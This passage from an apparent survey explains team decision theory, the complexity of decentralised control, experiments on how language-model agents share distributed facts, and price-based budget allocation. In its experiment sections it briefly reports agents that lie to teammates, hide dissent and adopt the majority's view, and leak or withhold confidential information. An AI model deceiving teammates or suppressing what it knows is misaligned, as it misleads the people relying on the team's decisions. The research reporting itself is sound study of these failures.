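Some dynamic teams are no harder than static ones because the later agent also knows everything the earlier agent knew when it acted. The later agent can then work out the earlier action from the earlier agent's rule, so it learns nothing new by observing that action's effect. Yüksel and Saldi call this information structure partially nested. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are optimal in such teams if the payoff is quadratic, the system is linear and the uncertainty is normally distributed. A linear rule multiplies each observation by a fixed number and adds the results.

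Many expected linear rules to be optimal for all teams of this mathematical type, until Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample in 1968. It has two agents and two steps:

1. A number X₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first agent sees it exactly.
2. The first agent moves the number by any amount U₁, at a cost of 0.04 × U₁². The result is X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
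3. The second agent sees X₁ plus random noise with standard deviation 1. It does not see X₀ and cannot talk to the first agent.
4. The second agent names a number U₂, and the team pays (X₁ − U₂)². In effect, the second agent has to guess X₁.

The two agents try to minimise the expected sum of both costs. For any rule the first agent uses, the second agent's best guess is the average value of X₁ given what it saw, so the hard part is choosing the first agent's rule.

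If the first agent does nothing, the second agent's guess has an expected squared error of 0.962. The best linear rules barely improve on this, with a cost of 0.960. Witsenhausen instead proposed moving every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. This greatly raises the first agent's cost, but the noise is small compared with the distance between 5 and −5, so the second agent can almost always tell which of the two the number is. Bansal and Başar later lowered the cost by choosing targets closer to zero. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) lists these and later improvements, and adds its own.

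| First agent's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to 5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Move to 3.99 or −3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Staircase with slightly sloping steps | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The staircase, which Kron and colleagues found by computer, rounds the number to one of several levels. The levels are close enough together that the first agent doesn't have to move the number far, but far enough apart for the second agent to distinguish them most of the time. The staircase's cost is less than a fifth of the best linear rule's. Mitter and Sahai proved that, for other settings, the best linear rule's cost can be arbitrarily many times that of a nonlinear rule.

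The first agent's action both changes the number and gives the second agent information about it. If the first agent's local objective penalised only its own moves, it would do nothing. Similarly, a sub-agent whose instructions reward finishing fast might not put its output in the standard format that the next agent needs. Giving both agents G as their objective is not enough either. In the best linear pair of rules, each rule is the best reply to the other, so the pair is a person-by-person optimum, but its cost is nearly six times that of the staircase. Radner's theorem does not apply, even though the cost is a sum of squares, because the second agent's observation includes the first agent's action, which makes the expected cost non-convex in the two rules together.

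Kron and colleagues also improved one agent's rule at a time, a method that can get stuck in this way. They reduced the risk by starting with a high penalty for moving, at which the first agent should do very little, and lowering it in stages. The steps appeared as they lowered the penalty.

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) settled when linear rules are optimal. They are always optimal if the starting number's standard deviation is at most half that of the noise. If the starting number's standard deviation is 5, they become optimal only when moving costs about a hundred times as much as in the table. Where linear rules are not optimal, the best first rule is so irregular that no finite formula built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms can describe it exactly. This does not rule out formulas that come very close to the lowest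 cost.

If the first agent could send X₀ to the second in a message, it could leave the number unchanged, the second could name it exactly, and the total cost would be zero. Signalling through actions can substitute for messages, but it requires a code that both agents know. Witsenhausen's agents agree on their rules in advance, which agents that have never worked together cannot do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in a game where a light could signal "cat" or "dog" to a partner. The model found no inherent reason to prefer either code, guessed that "on" would usually mean the first option, and compared a possible 10 points with a safe alternative worth 5.

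### How hard it is to find the best rules

Witsenhausen's agents act once each, but when agents act repeatedly, they face what computer scientists call a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and acts on what it has observed so far. Together, the actions change the state according to known probabilities and earn one shared reward. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs, with a prompt as the observation and a separate context for each agent.

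The number of possible rules grows extremely fast. Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 at each of five steps and picks one of two actions each time. It can encounter 62 different histories, so it has 2⁶² possible rules, and two such agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of rules.

A cleverer method might avoid searching through them all, but Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no method can do so efficiently in every case. For a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states, they compared three problems:

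- With one agent that sees the full state, finding the best rule is P-complete, so a computer can do it in polynomial time.
- With one agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.
- With two or more agents that see different things, it is NEXP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method exists, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

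The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to fill a square grid with tiles when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the team problem, each of two agents sees a randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so its answer has to fit every possibility. The team can avoid all losses only if the agents' methods for choosing tiles describe a valid tiling of the whole grid, whereas a single agent that saw both positions would only need two tiles that fit together. The grid can be enormous even when the problem description is short, because twenty binary digits are enough to specify a grid with about a trillion squares.

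Finding an approximate answer is no easier in the worst case. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) points out that getting within a fixed distance of the best value is also NEXP-complete. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a method that runs in substantially less than doubly exponential time therefore cannot guarantee how far its answer is from the best one.

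Approximate methods can still work well. The same paper describes methods that handle hundreds of agents, and Seuken (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, found that such techniques perform "surprisingly well". But it is hard to know how well. Comparing a team with a single agent that has all the information sets too high a standard. In the quadratic example at q = 0.5, that agent would score 2.67, while two agents with private signals can score at most 2. A team that scores 2 would therefore appear to waste a quarter of the possible value, even though it could not have scored higher with the information its agents had.

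### What shared information makes easier

The hardness results concern the worst case, and many real teams have structure that helps. Some problems are easier because each agent's actions affect only its own part of the environment, according to *MAA* (2012). Others are easier because the agents share some of their information.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use this shared information to turn a team problem into a problem for one decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the information all the agents share. Because it lacks their private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which specifies an action for every private observation the agent might make, rather than choosing its action directly. A lead agent does something similar when it writes "merge the change if your tests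 pass, and otherwise revert it". The coordinator doesn't have to exist, since every agent can work out the same prescriptions from the shared information.

In a small example, two agents each see one shared bit and one private bit and choose between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible rules, so a direct search evaluates 256 pairs of rules. Once the shared bit is fixed, each agent has only four ways to respond to its private bit, which makes 16 pairs. Searching separately for each value of the shared bit takes 32 evaluations and still finds the best rules.

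How much the common information approach helps depends on how much information stays private. Teneketzis, in *The Common Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, describes two extremes: if agents share all information, the problem reduces to that of one agent with a partial view, and if they share none, the coordinator faces the original problem. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, list arrangements in between, such as sharing everything after a fixed delay or at regular intervals. A shared log that agents update every few steps works similarly, because only the most recent observations remain private. For several such arrangements, and under some further assumptions, *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives a method that comes as close as desired to the team optimum in quasi-polynomial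 time, which is slightly slower than polynomial time.

Large numbers of agents are also easier to handle when the agents are similar. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, treat agents of the same type as interchangeable and track how many follow each rule, rather than which ones do. This keeps the problem from growing exponentially with the number of agents, but it requires a symmetry that disappears once the agents have different roles.

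## How well AI agents pool what they know

Team theory describes the best a team could do with what its members know, and experiments show how close language-model agents come to that. In most of the experiments below, the agents can talk to each other. One agent with all the facts is then a reasonable benchmark, because the team could do equally well if every agent passed on what it knew.

### Facts that a decision depends on

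Park and colleagues built TeamGym from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, tax problems, company filings, medical records and program code. In one problem, agents must work out how many digital customers CVS Health had in 2022 per billion dollars of revenue in each of three business segments, and which segment had the highest ratio. The answer depends on four numbers, and an agent with only one of them can't calculate any of the ratios. The company had 47 million digital customers, and the segments' revenues were $91.4 billion, $169.2 billion and $106.6 billion. The ratios are therefore 0.51, 0.28 and 0.44 million customers per billion dollars, and the first segment's is the highest.

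Facts like these are pivotal, meaning that together they are enough for the right decision, but the decision is uncertain if any one is missing. To find them, Park and colleagues start from a problem whose answer they know and collect the passages that support it. They then remove one passage at a time, have a model check whether the answer still follows, and discard the passage if it does. A model not involved in this process later rechecked 40 problems and agreed in 129 of 134 cases that the missing fact mattered. For the longest coding tasks, they use a looser test based on trial repairs, because many different repairs can work.

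The main experiment used eight models and compared three conditions on the same problems. In the two team conditions, a coordinator questioned one agent at a time and then made the decision.

| Who has the pivotal facts | Average success over 12 collections |
|---|---|
| One agent has all of them | 63.4% |
| Each agent in a team has one | 40.5% |
| Each agent has one, somewhere in its source documents | 20.6% |

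Spreading the facts across a team lowered success by 22.9 points, and making the agents find the facts themselves lowered it by another 19.9.

Part of the first loss comes from technical failures that have little to do with sharing knowledge. In the legal problems, 276 team runs ended because the software could not parse an agent's reply, and most of those replies came from two Claude models. Counting only runs that reached a valid decision lowers the legal communication loss from 25.5 points to 20.5.

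The second loss also affects single agents, which can miss facts in long documents. A single GPT-5.5 agent that read all the documents solved 26 of 30 contract problems, while a team of GPT-5.5 agents solved 27. On banking regulations, the single agent did better, solving 16 of 18 problems to the team's 10. A single agent also cannot always read everything. About 17% of the single-agent runs with full documents exceeded the model's context window, including four in five of the runs on code.

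### Where the facts get lost

Park and colleagues then changed one part of the process at a time, often replaying recorded conversations, to see what was going wrong.

On 59 finance problems, teams of Qwen3 models did much worse with a coordinator than without one when one agent held all but one of the facts, partly because the coordinator asked narrow questions. It nearly always called on the right agent, but it asked about one topic and got an answer on that topic. In one case it asked how a bank recognised its fees, and the agent left out most of its evidence on taxes, pay and an acquisition. Replaying the same order of speakers with each question replaced by "It is your turn to contribute" raised the success rate from 37.3% to 64.1%. Keeping the original questions but listing the topics the agent had evidence on, and asking it to cover each, raised the rate to 50.6%.

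Agents with nothing relevant to add can do even more damage. In 44 tax problems, two agents held all the pivotal facts and four to ten others held none. When all the agents answered at once, the team succeeded 69.7% of the time. Giving source documents only to the agents without pivotal facts cut this to 22.5%, and those agents wrote nearly four times as much. When Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages and regenerated only the final decision, success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%.

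This departs from team theory, where an extra message can never lower the best achievable result because a decision rule can ignore it. These models did not reliably ignore irrelevant messages, so each one can make the decision worse, and an agent told only to contribute has no reason to consider that effect. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for teams in which several agents direct a builder, where noisy messages did less lasting harm than false or irrelevant ones.

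An agent that reads its teammates' messages may combine an earlier fact with its own and draw a useful conclusion, or it may build on someone's mistake. To compare the two effects, Park and colleagues edited transcripts from Qwen3 teams and regenerated the decisions. Adding the agents' correct inferences to the bare facts raised success by 14.6 to 17.7 points when a Qwen3 model made the decision, and by 5.7 to 8.2 points when GPT-5.5 did. Removing sentences that built on an earlier error raised it by 1.3 to 7.6 points, and the gain was statistically clear only for teams of the larger Qwen3 model. The useful inferences therefore affected success more than the spread of errors did, though by a smaller margin when the decision-maker could draw the inferences itself.

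Very short messages also lose facts. For GPT-5.5 on 53 legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (perhaps 25 to 100 words) increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain. Qwen3-32B showed no consistent benefit from longer messages.

All this means that no one pattern of communication is best everywhere. The tax problems show how the ranking depends on who holds what.

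| What agents receive | Who holds the facts | Coordinator picks each speaker | All answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | One fact per agent | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Facts only | One agent has all but one | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Facts and documents | One fact per agent | 35.9% | 28.5% |
| Facts and documents | One agent has all but one | 35.6% | 23.2% |

When agents have only facts, the coordinator does clearly better if the facts are spread out, but not if one agent has nearly all of them. The lead returns when documents are added, probably because a coordinator can leave out the uninformed agents. Across the six legal collections, letting each speaker choose the next beat simultaneous answers by 3.9 points when every agent knew one of the facts, but was 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra agent with no fact. An organisation that doesn't know where its information is will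 have trouble choosing between these patterns.

### When the shared evidence points the wrong way

In TeamGym, a careful coordinator can notice that facts are missing. Hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists devised for human groups in the 1980s, are harder because the facts that everyone has support the wrong answer. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that, across 65 studies, groups spent much more of their discussion on what everyone knew than on what only one member knew, and solved far fewer problems than groups with complete information.

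Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which agents choose where to evacuate. All the agents know that one town is reachable by a bridge and another by a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Two other agents each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel. The right choice is the hill, which has a driveway, but no agent has grounds to choose it before they talk.

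In its August 2026 study, Anthropic ran tasks of this type in which groups of four agents voted between two options, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance, as happens when agents mainly discuss the misleading evidence they share.

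Li and colleagues found the same gap on 65 tasks with 15 models. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for single agents with complete information. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. To test whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message on 18 of the tasks. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they saw them.

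In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups told to share all information scored only 46.7%. A short procedure did better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this procedure raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80% without telling the agents that they knew different things.

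Full disclosure works well when agents hold only a few short facts. In the tax problems, agents that shared too much material from long documents ruined the decision. Some facts are also confidential. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests agents in 160 workplace scenarios with rules about who may learn what, and the best model scored 0.62 out of 1. Agents both revealed information they should have kept private and withheld information their colleagues needed.

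Even when agents discuss their disagreements, the majority can absorb the minority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. If it hides its view, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. If it speaks, open disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. When only a few agents are right, their number is multiplied each round by

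1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows when c, the share of disagreements that agents hide, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 16% a round if agents hide 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% if they hide 70%.

In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold, as the formula predicts. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit. More surprisingly, turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased it, because reasoning models more readily adopted the majority's answer as their own. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to voice every disagreement, only one of four models improved. The other three already gave the same answer in private as in public, so they had little hidden disagreement to voice.

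Agents can fail even when they share information readily. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a maximum, among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent knew that its data mattered, and the agents exchanged data actively, often in a sensible pattern such as sending everything to one agent. Yet the best of three open-weight models scored only 36.9% on average. Some agents submitted an answer too early, including one that had heard from only 28 of 100 agents. Others had all the data but made a mistake in combining them. Producing a sorted list from 50 agents' data is harder than putting together a few facts about an evacuation.

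### Why more trust is not the answer

A hidden-profile group fails when its members don't give enough weight to one agent with an unusual fact. But trusting other agents more can be dangerous, as Anthropic's other experiment shows. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%.

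Suppose three agents agree and one dissents. In half of such cases the dissenter has a decisive fact, and in the other half its report is false. A listener that sides with the dissenter with probability t is right with probability t in the first half and 1 − t in the second, so its overall accuracy is ½t + ½(1 − t) = ½ for any t. With a higher t, the listener wrongly rejects the dissenter less often but wrongly believes it more often.

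To do better, the listener has to tell the cases apart, and it can check what the dissenter's report conflicts with. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts observed, whereas the agent that knows about the dam contradicts only the group's conclusion. This check doesn't help if a scout lies about something nobody else can see, so the listener then needs a record of how reliable that scout has been. Anthropic notes that people have reputations, courts and peer review for such problems, and that agents don't yet have equivalents. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve on one failure without getting worse on the other.

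### Training on the team's result

Park and colleagues also tried training agents to work together, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They rewarded the model only for the quality of the team's final decision, so each agent's local objective was G itself.

In one experiment, a coordinator and its team trained jointly on commercial contracts. Their average score on contracts not used in training rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator went from questioning every agent in 81% of problems to doing so in all of them, and it kept its questions short, although neither habit was rewarded. When the team trained first and the coordinator afterwards, the score rose about as much, but the coordinator wrote long questions, usually beginning with a copy of the whole problem, and questioned every agent in only 67% of problems. Rewarding agents for the overall objective, G, evidently leaves a lot of room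 in how they achieve it.

The habits learned in training carried over to new material better than the gains in score did. On merger agreements, the jointly trained coordinator questioned every agent in all 26 problems, compared with 20 before training, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The team trained in two stages did not improve on these problems.

A second experiment had no coordinator, and each speaker chose the next. Training raised the score from 21.9% to 41.1% on one set of financial problems, and from 33.5% to 41.1% on a harder set, where the teams were larger than those used in training on that material. After training, more agents took part on both sets. To see whether the conversations had improved, Park and colleagues gave the transcripts from before and after training to the same GPT-5.5 decision-maker. On the first set, the trained team's transcripts led to better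 decisions and contained more of the pivotal facts. On the harder set, they contained the same share of those facts as before, 63.1%, and the decisions were no better. The trained team finished more of its runs, which probably explains much of its higher score there. Nearly half of its messages were exact repeats of earlier ones, about twice the share before training. Each experiment used only one training run, so another run might produce different habits.

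### Weak communication or weak models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and some are very small. The smallest in TeamGym, with 4 billion parameters, solved almost none of the finance problems even when it had every fact. GPT-5.5 lost much less than the average when facts were spread across a team, and its communication loss was between 0 and 7 points on six of the document collections. This result and Mythos 5's 85% on hidden profiles suggest that the average loss will shrink considerably as organisations move to stronger models.

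Some of the loss may remain even with more capable models. GPT-5.5 lost 31 points on medical records and 41 and 53 points on the two software collections. On the harder software collection, the other seven models solved nothing even alone, so they had no points to lose, and the average loss was smaller than GPT-5.5's. Each agent there held about 3,600 tokens of evidence on average, which is hard to pass on in a short message. Irrelevant messages in the tax problems also misled GPT-5.5 badly, more than they misled the smaller Qwen3 model.

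A model's skill at solving problems alone is a poor guide to how well it works in a group. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in groups than it did alone with all the facts, the largest gap of any model tested. GPT-4.1, an older model, improved from 3.7% to 80% when the only change was two rounds of structured exchange before the vote.

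## Using prices to divide a shared resource

Agents can use a price to divide a scarce resource without pooling everything they know. In the compute example from the first section, the best split of 12 units between two agents is 7 and 5. A lead agent that knew both value formulas could calculate this split. A price of 6 per unit produces the same split even if nobody knows both formulas, because each agent needs only its own formula to decide how many units to take at that price. Dual decomposition is a way to find such a price.

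### How a price splits the problem

With x units for the first agent and y for the second, the organisation wants to maximise G = (20x − x²) + (16y − y²), and the only connection between the agents is the limit x + y ≤ 12. Dual decomposition replaces the limit with a charge of λ for every unit above 12 and a credit of λ for every unit below it. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(x, y, λ) = (20x − x²) + (16y − y²) − λ(x + y − 12).

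The terms can be grouped by agent:

L = (20x − x² − λx) + (16y − y² − λy) + 12λ.

Each bracket contains only its own agent's amount, and 12λ contains neither amount. For any fixed λ, each agent can therefore maximise its own bracket without knowing anything about the other agent. Its local objective is the value of its work minus λ for each unit it uses.

An agent gains from using more compute as long as the extra compute is worth more than its price, λ. The value of the first agent's work rises at a rate of 20 − 2x, so the agent stops at x = 10 − λ/2. The second stops at y = 8 − λ/2. Their total demand is 18 − λ units, which equals 12 when λ is 6. The first agent then uses 7 units and the second uses 5.

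No other split gives a higher G. After paying for its units, the first agent keeps 91 − 42 = 49 and the second keeps 55 − 30 = 25. Neither agent could keep more at this price, so under any allocation they keep at most 74 between them. Under any allocation within the limit, they pay at most 12 × 6 = 72. G is what they keep plus what they pay, so it is at most 74 + 72 = 146, which the split of 7 and 5 achieves.

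Whatever the two formulas are, if agents facing a price choose amounts that add up exactly to the limit, the result is the best possible. The formulas do affect whether such a price exists. Any price gives an upper bound on G, calculated in the same way. The bound is 164 at a price of 0, 150.5 at a price of 3 and 146 at a price of 6. The lowest bound over all prices equals the best achievable G. This property, called strong duality, holds here because the values are concave and the limit applies to a simple sum. Ties and indivisible tasks can prevent a price from producing the best division, as the next section explains.

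The price of 6 is also the shadow price of compute, which the organisation can use to decide whether to buy more. An extra tenth of a unit raises the best achievable G from 146 to 146.595, a rate of almost 6 per unit. A whole extra unit raises it by 5.5, since additional compute becomes less valuable as the supply grows. With a supply of 18 units, the price would be zero.

A price also charges an agent for its spillover. An eighth unit is worth only 5 to the first agent, so at a price of 6 it no longer gains by taking that unit from the second. However, the priced objective isn't factored. If the second agent left some units idle, the first could raise G by 5 by taking one, but the price would still discourage it. A price gives the right signal only when it matches current demand.

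### Finding the price

The centre, which might be a lead agent or a simple program, can find the price without seeing either formula:

1. The centre announces a price.
2. Each agent replies with the amount that maximises its value minus its charges.
3. The centre adds up the requests and changes the price by a step size α times the excess over the limit. It never sets a price below zero.
4. The centre and the agents repeat this until the requests fit the limit.

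The new price is max(0, λ + α(x + y − 12)). With a step size of 0.5 and a starting price of 0, the first rounds go as follows.

| Price | First agent's request | Second agent's request | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 7.75 | 5.75 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 5.25 | 7.375 | 5.375 | 12.75 | 0.75 |

Each round halves the distance between the price and 6. In general, a round multiplies that distance by 1 − α, so a step size of 1 reaches 6 in one round. With a step size of 1.5, the price overshoots to 9, then goes to 4.5 and 6.75, and still converges. With a step size of 2, the price jumps from 0 to 12. At that price the agents want only 6 units in total, so the price falls back to 0 and keeps alternating between 0 and 12 indefinitely.

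The centre may not know which step sizes are safe, because this depends on how strongly the agents react to the price. If 100 agents like these shared a larger pool, a price rise of 1 would reduce their total requests by 50 units, and the step size would have to be below 0.04. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) recommends a small constant step when the problem is smooth, and steps that shrink over time when it isn't. In one of its examples, two parts, each with 20 variables, shared two limits. After about five rounds, the best solution found was very close to the bound on the optimal value.

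Until the price settles, the requests may exceed the limit, so the centre can either make the agents wait or scale their requests down. At a price of 3, the agents request 25% more than the limit. Dividing both requests by 1.25 gives 6.8 and 5.2, for a G of 145.92. If the agents have also reported their values, the centre can tell that this is within 4.6 of the best result, because the upper bound at this price is 150.5.

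In the basic procedure, each agent needs to know only its own formula and the price, and the centre needs to know only the limit and the total requested. In each round, the centre sends one number and each agent sends one number. This is much less communication than the fact-sharing tasks in the previous section required, but it relies on agents reporting their demand truthfully, which a later section discusses.

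If there are several scarce resources, each has its own price. In a network example from Boyd and colleagues' notes, the price of a data flow is the sum of the prices on the links it uses. Each link's price rises when traffic exceeds its capacity and falls when there is spare capacity. The update uses only the traffic on that link, so the network doesn't need a central coordinator. *Walrasian Equilibrium and Centralized Distributed Optimization* (Ivanova, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2018) describes another version in which the agents control the prices. It also notes that the economic literature had proved only that such methods converge, so an organisation can't use those results to predict how many rounds it will need.

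The centre can instead set the amounts and ask each agent what more compute would be worth to it. Boyd and colleagues call this primal decomposition. If each agent starts with 6 units, the first might report that more compute is worth 8 per unit and the second that it is worth 4. The centre then moves compute from the second to the first. When the first has 7 units and the second has 5, both report 6, and the centre stops. The allocation stays within the limit throughout, which is useful if the agents are already working.

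### A centre and its divisions

In simple price adjustment, the centre uses only the latest requests, whereas in Dantzig and Wolfe's *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (1960) it keeps every plan it receives. The centre sends out prices, and the manager of each part replies with the best plan at those prices. The centre then finds the best mix of all the plans received so far that satisfies the shared limits. The value of one more unit of each shared resource in that mix becomes that resource's next price.

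Suppose the two agents in the compute example use this procedure, and each can also propose using nothing. In the first round the price is 0. The first agent proposes a plan that uses 10 units and is worth 100, and the second proposes one that uses 8 units and is worth 64. The coordinator takes all of the first plan and a quarter of the second. Together these use 12 units and have an estimated value of 116. Any extra compute would go to the second plan, where it is worth 8 per unit, so the next price is 8.

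| Price | First agent's plan | Second agent's plan | Estimated value of the best mix | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units, worth 100 | 8 units, worth 64 | 116 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 units, worth 84 | 4 units, worth 48 | 140 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 units, worth 96 | 6 units, worth 60 | 144 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 units, worth 91 | 5 units, worth 55 | 146 | – |

The coordinator reaches the exact answer in the fourth round. Dantzig and Wolfe showed that their process always finishes when values and limits are linear. The process needs larger messages than simple price adjustment, because each agent reports the value of each plan as well as the amount of the resource it uses. Unlike in simple price adjustment, the coordinator chooses the final mix of plans and tells each agent what to do.

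Dantzig and Wolfe saw this as a reason to decentralise decisions within a firm. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* (Baumol and Fabian, 1964) developed that interpretation for a company with several divisions, and showed that in many cases no set of prices would lead the divisions to choose independently what is best for the company.

The process that Arrow and Hurwicz (1951) proposed in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* asks less of each agent. In its basic form, an agent doesn't calculate its best amount. It gradually uses more while extra compute is worth more than the price, and less when it is worth less. Meanwhile, the price rises if total use is above the limit and falls if it is below. In the compute example, the three speeds of change are:

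- 20 − 2x − λ for the first agent's amount
- 16 − 2y − λ for the second agent's amount
- x + y − 12 for the price

All three are zero at amounts of 7 and 5 and a price of 6. This is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, where it is highest with respect to the amounts and lowest with respect to the price. An agent only needs to judge whether a little more compute would be worth the price, which may be easier than writing a complete value formula. But if the values have no curvature, the basic process can circle the answer without reaching it. Arrow and Hurwicz used a modified Lagrangian that adds curvature.

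According to the encyclopedia entry *Hurwicz, Leonid*, the gradient process proved inferior to Dantzig's simplex method as a method of calculation, even though the simplex method was designed for linear problems. The gradient process remained of interest for longer as a model of organisations. *Studies in Resource Allocation Processes* (1977), a collection of Arrow and Hurwicz's work, treats the coordination of units within a large organisation as one of the central questions of economics.

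Later methods make price adjustment steadier by giving agents a reason not to change their requests too abruptly. One is the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, which Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011) review in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*. When agents share a resource, it works roughly as follows:

1. The centre gives each agent a target, which is its previous amount minus an equal share of the previous excess.
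2. Each agent maximises its value minus its charges and a penalty for moving away from the target.
3. The centre adjusts the price as before.

Suppose the agents in the compute example start with 6 units each and a price of 0, and the penalty is twice the squared distance from the target. The step size is still 2, which made the price alternate for ever without the penalty, but the price now goes from 0 to 4, then 5.33 and 5.78, and approaches 6. The 2011 review interprets the penalty as each agent's commitment to help clear the market. The penalty's effect disappears as the price settles, so it doesn't distort the final split. Such penalties also help in some problems where values are not strictly concave and ordinary price adjustment may fail.

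### Token and money budgets for language models

Several recent systems use a shadow price to divide a budget for language models. In the three described below, a central program estimates what extra spending is worth, finds the price and uses it to set spending limits, without ever passing the price to the models.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, divide a money budget among the phases of a job. Their main test is a coding team that plans a solution, breaks it into parts, implements it and then refines it. Before work starts, a language model estimates three things for each phase: how many tokens it needs to reach about 50% of its potential quality, how many it needs to reach about 90%, and how high that potential is. ZEBRA then fits a curve of the form

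value = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

where x is the money spent, a is the highest achievable value and b measures how quickly the phase approaches it. For example, if a phase needs 1,000 tokens for 50% and 4,000 for 90%, the two points imply rates of 0.69 and 0.58 per thousand tokens. ZEBRA takes their geometric mean, 0.63, and converts it to a rate per dollar.

A solver then searches for the price at which the phases' spending adds up to the budget. A phase gets nothing if its first dollar would be worth less than the price. One version of ZEBRA adds the phases' values, and the other multiplies them because a failure in one phase can ruin the whole job. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the same solver works for both.

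The test used 150 programming tasks, with 15 runs for each combination of task, budget and method. With half the money it would normally spend, the team kept 94.4% of its normal score under the multiplying version, 92.0% under the adding version and 88.1% when a language model divided the budget directly. The methods did about equally well on easy tasks at this budget. The difference came from medium and hard tasks, where ZEBRA gave much more to refinement, while the language model used nearly the same split for every task.

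The solver was responsible for much of the improvement. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave the language model the fitted curves but let it choose the split, the score was more than 4 points lower than with the solver. The estimates also mattered, since using another task's curves lowered the score. A much simpler method, dividing the budget in proportion to what each phase normally uses, matched the adding version and was only about 1 point behind the multiplying version. Unlike ZEBRA, it needs records from earlier runs of the same team.

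Estimating the curves also takes substantial resources. When the budget was half of normal spending, the estimates used about a third as much as the budget itself, and the main results did not count this use against the budget. When it was counted, ZEBRA still had an advantage at 80% of normal spending. At 50%, its advantage on a set of question-answering tasks was no longer statistically clear. An equal split also did as well as ZEBRA on those tasks, where ZEBRA's own split was nearly equal. Finding a price is therefore most useful when the budget is small compared with the work but large compared with the resources needed for the estimates.

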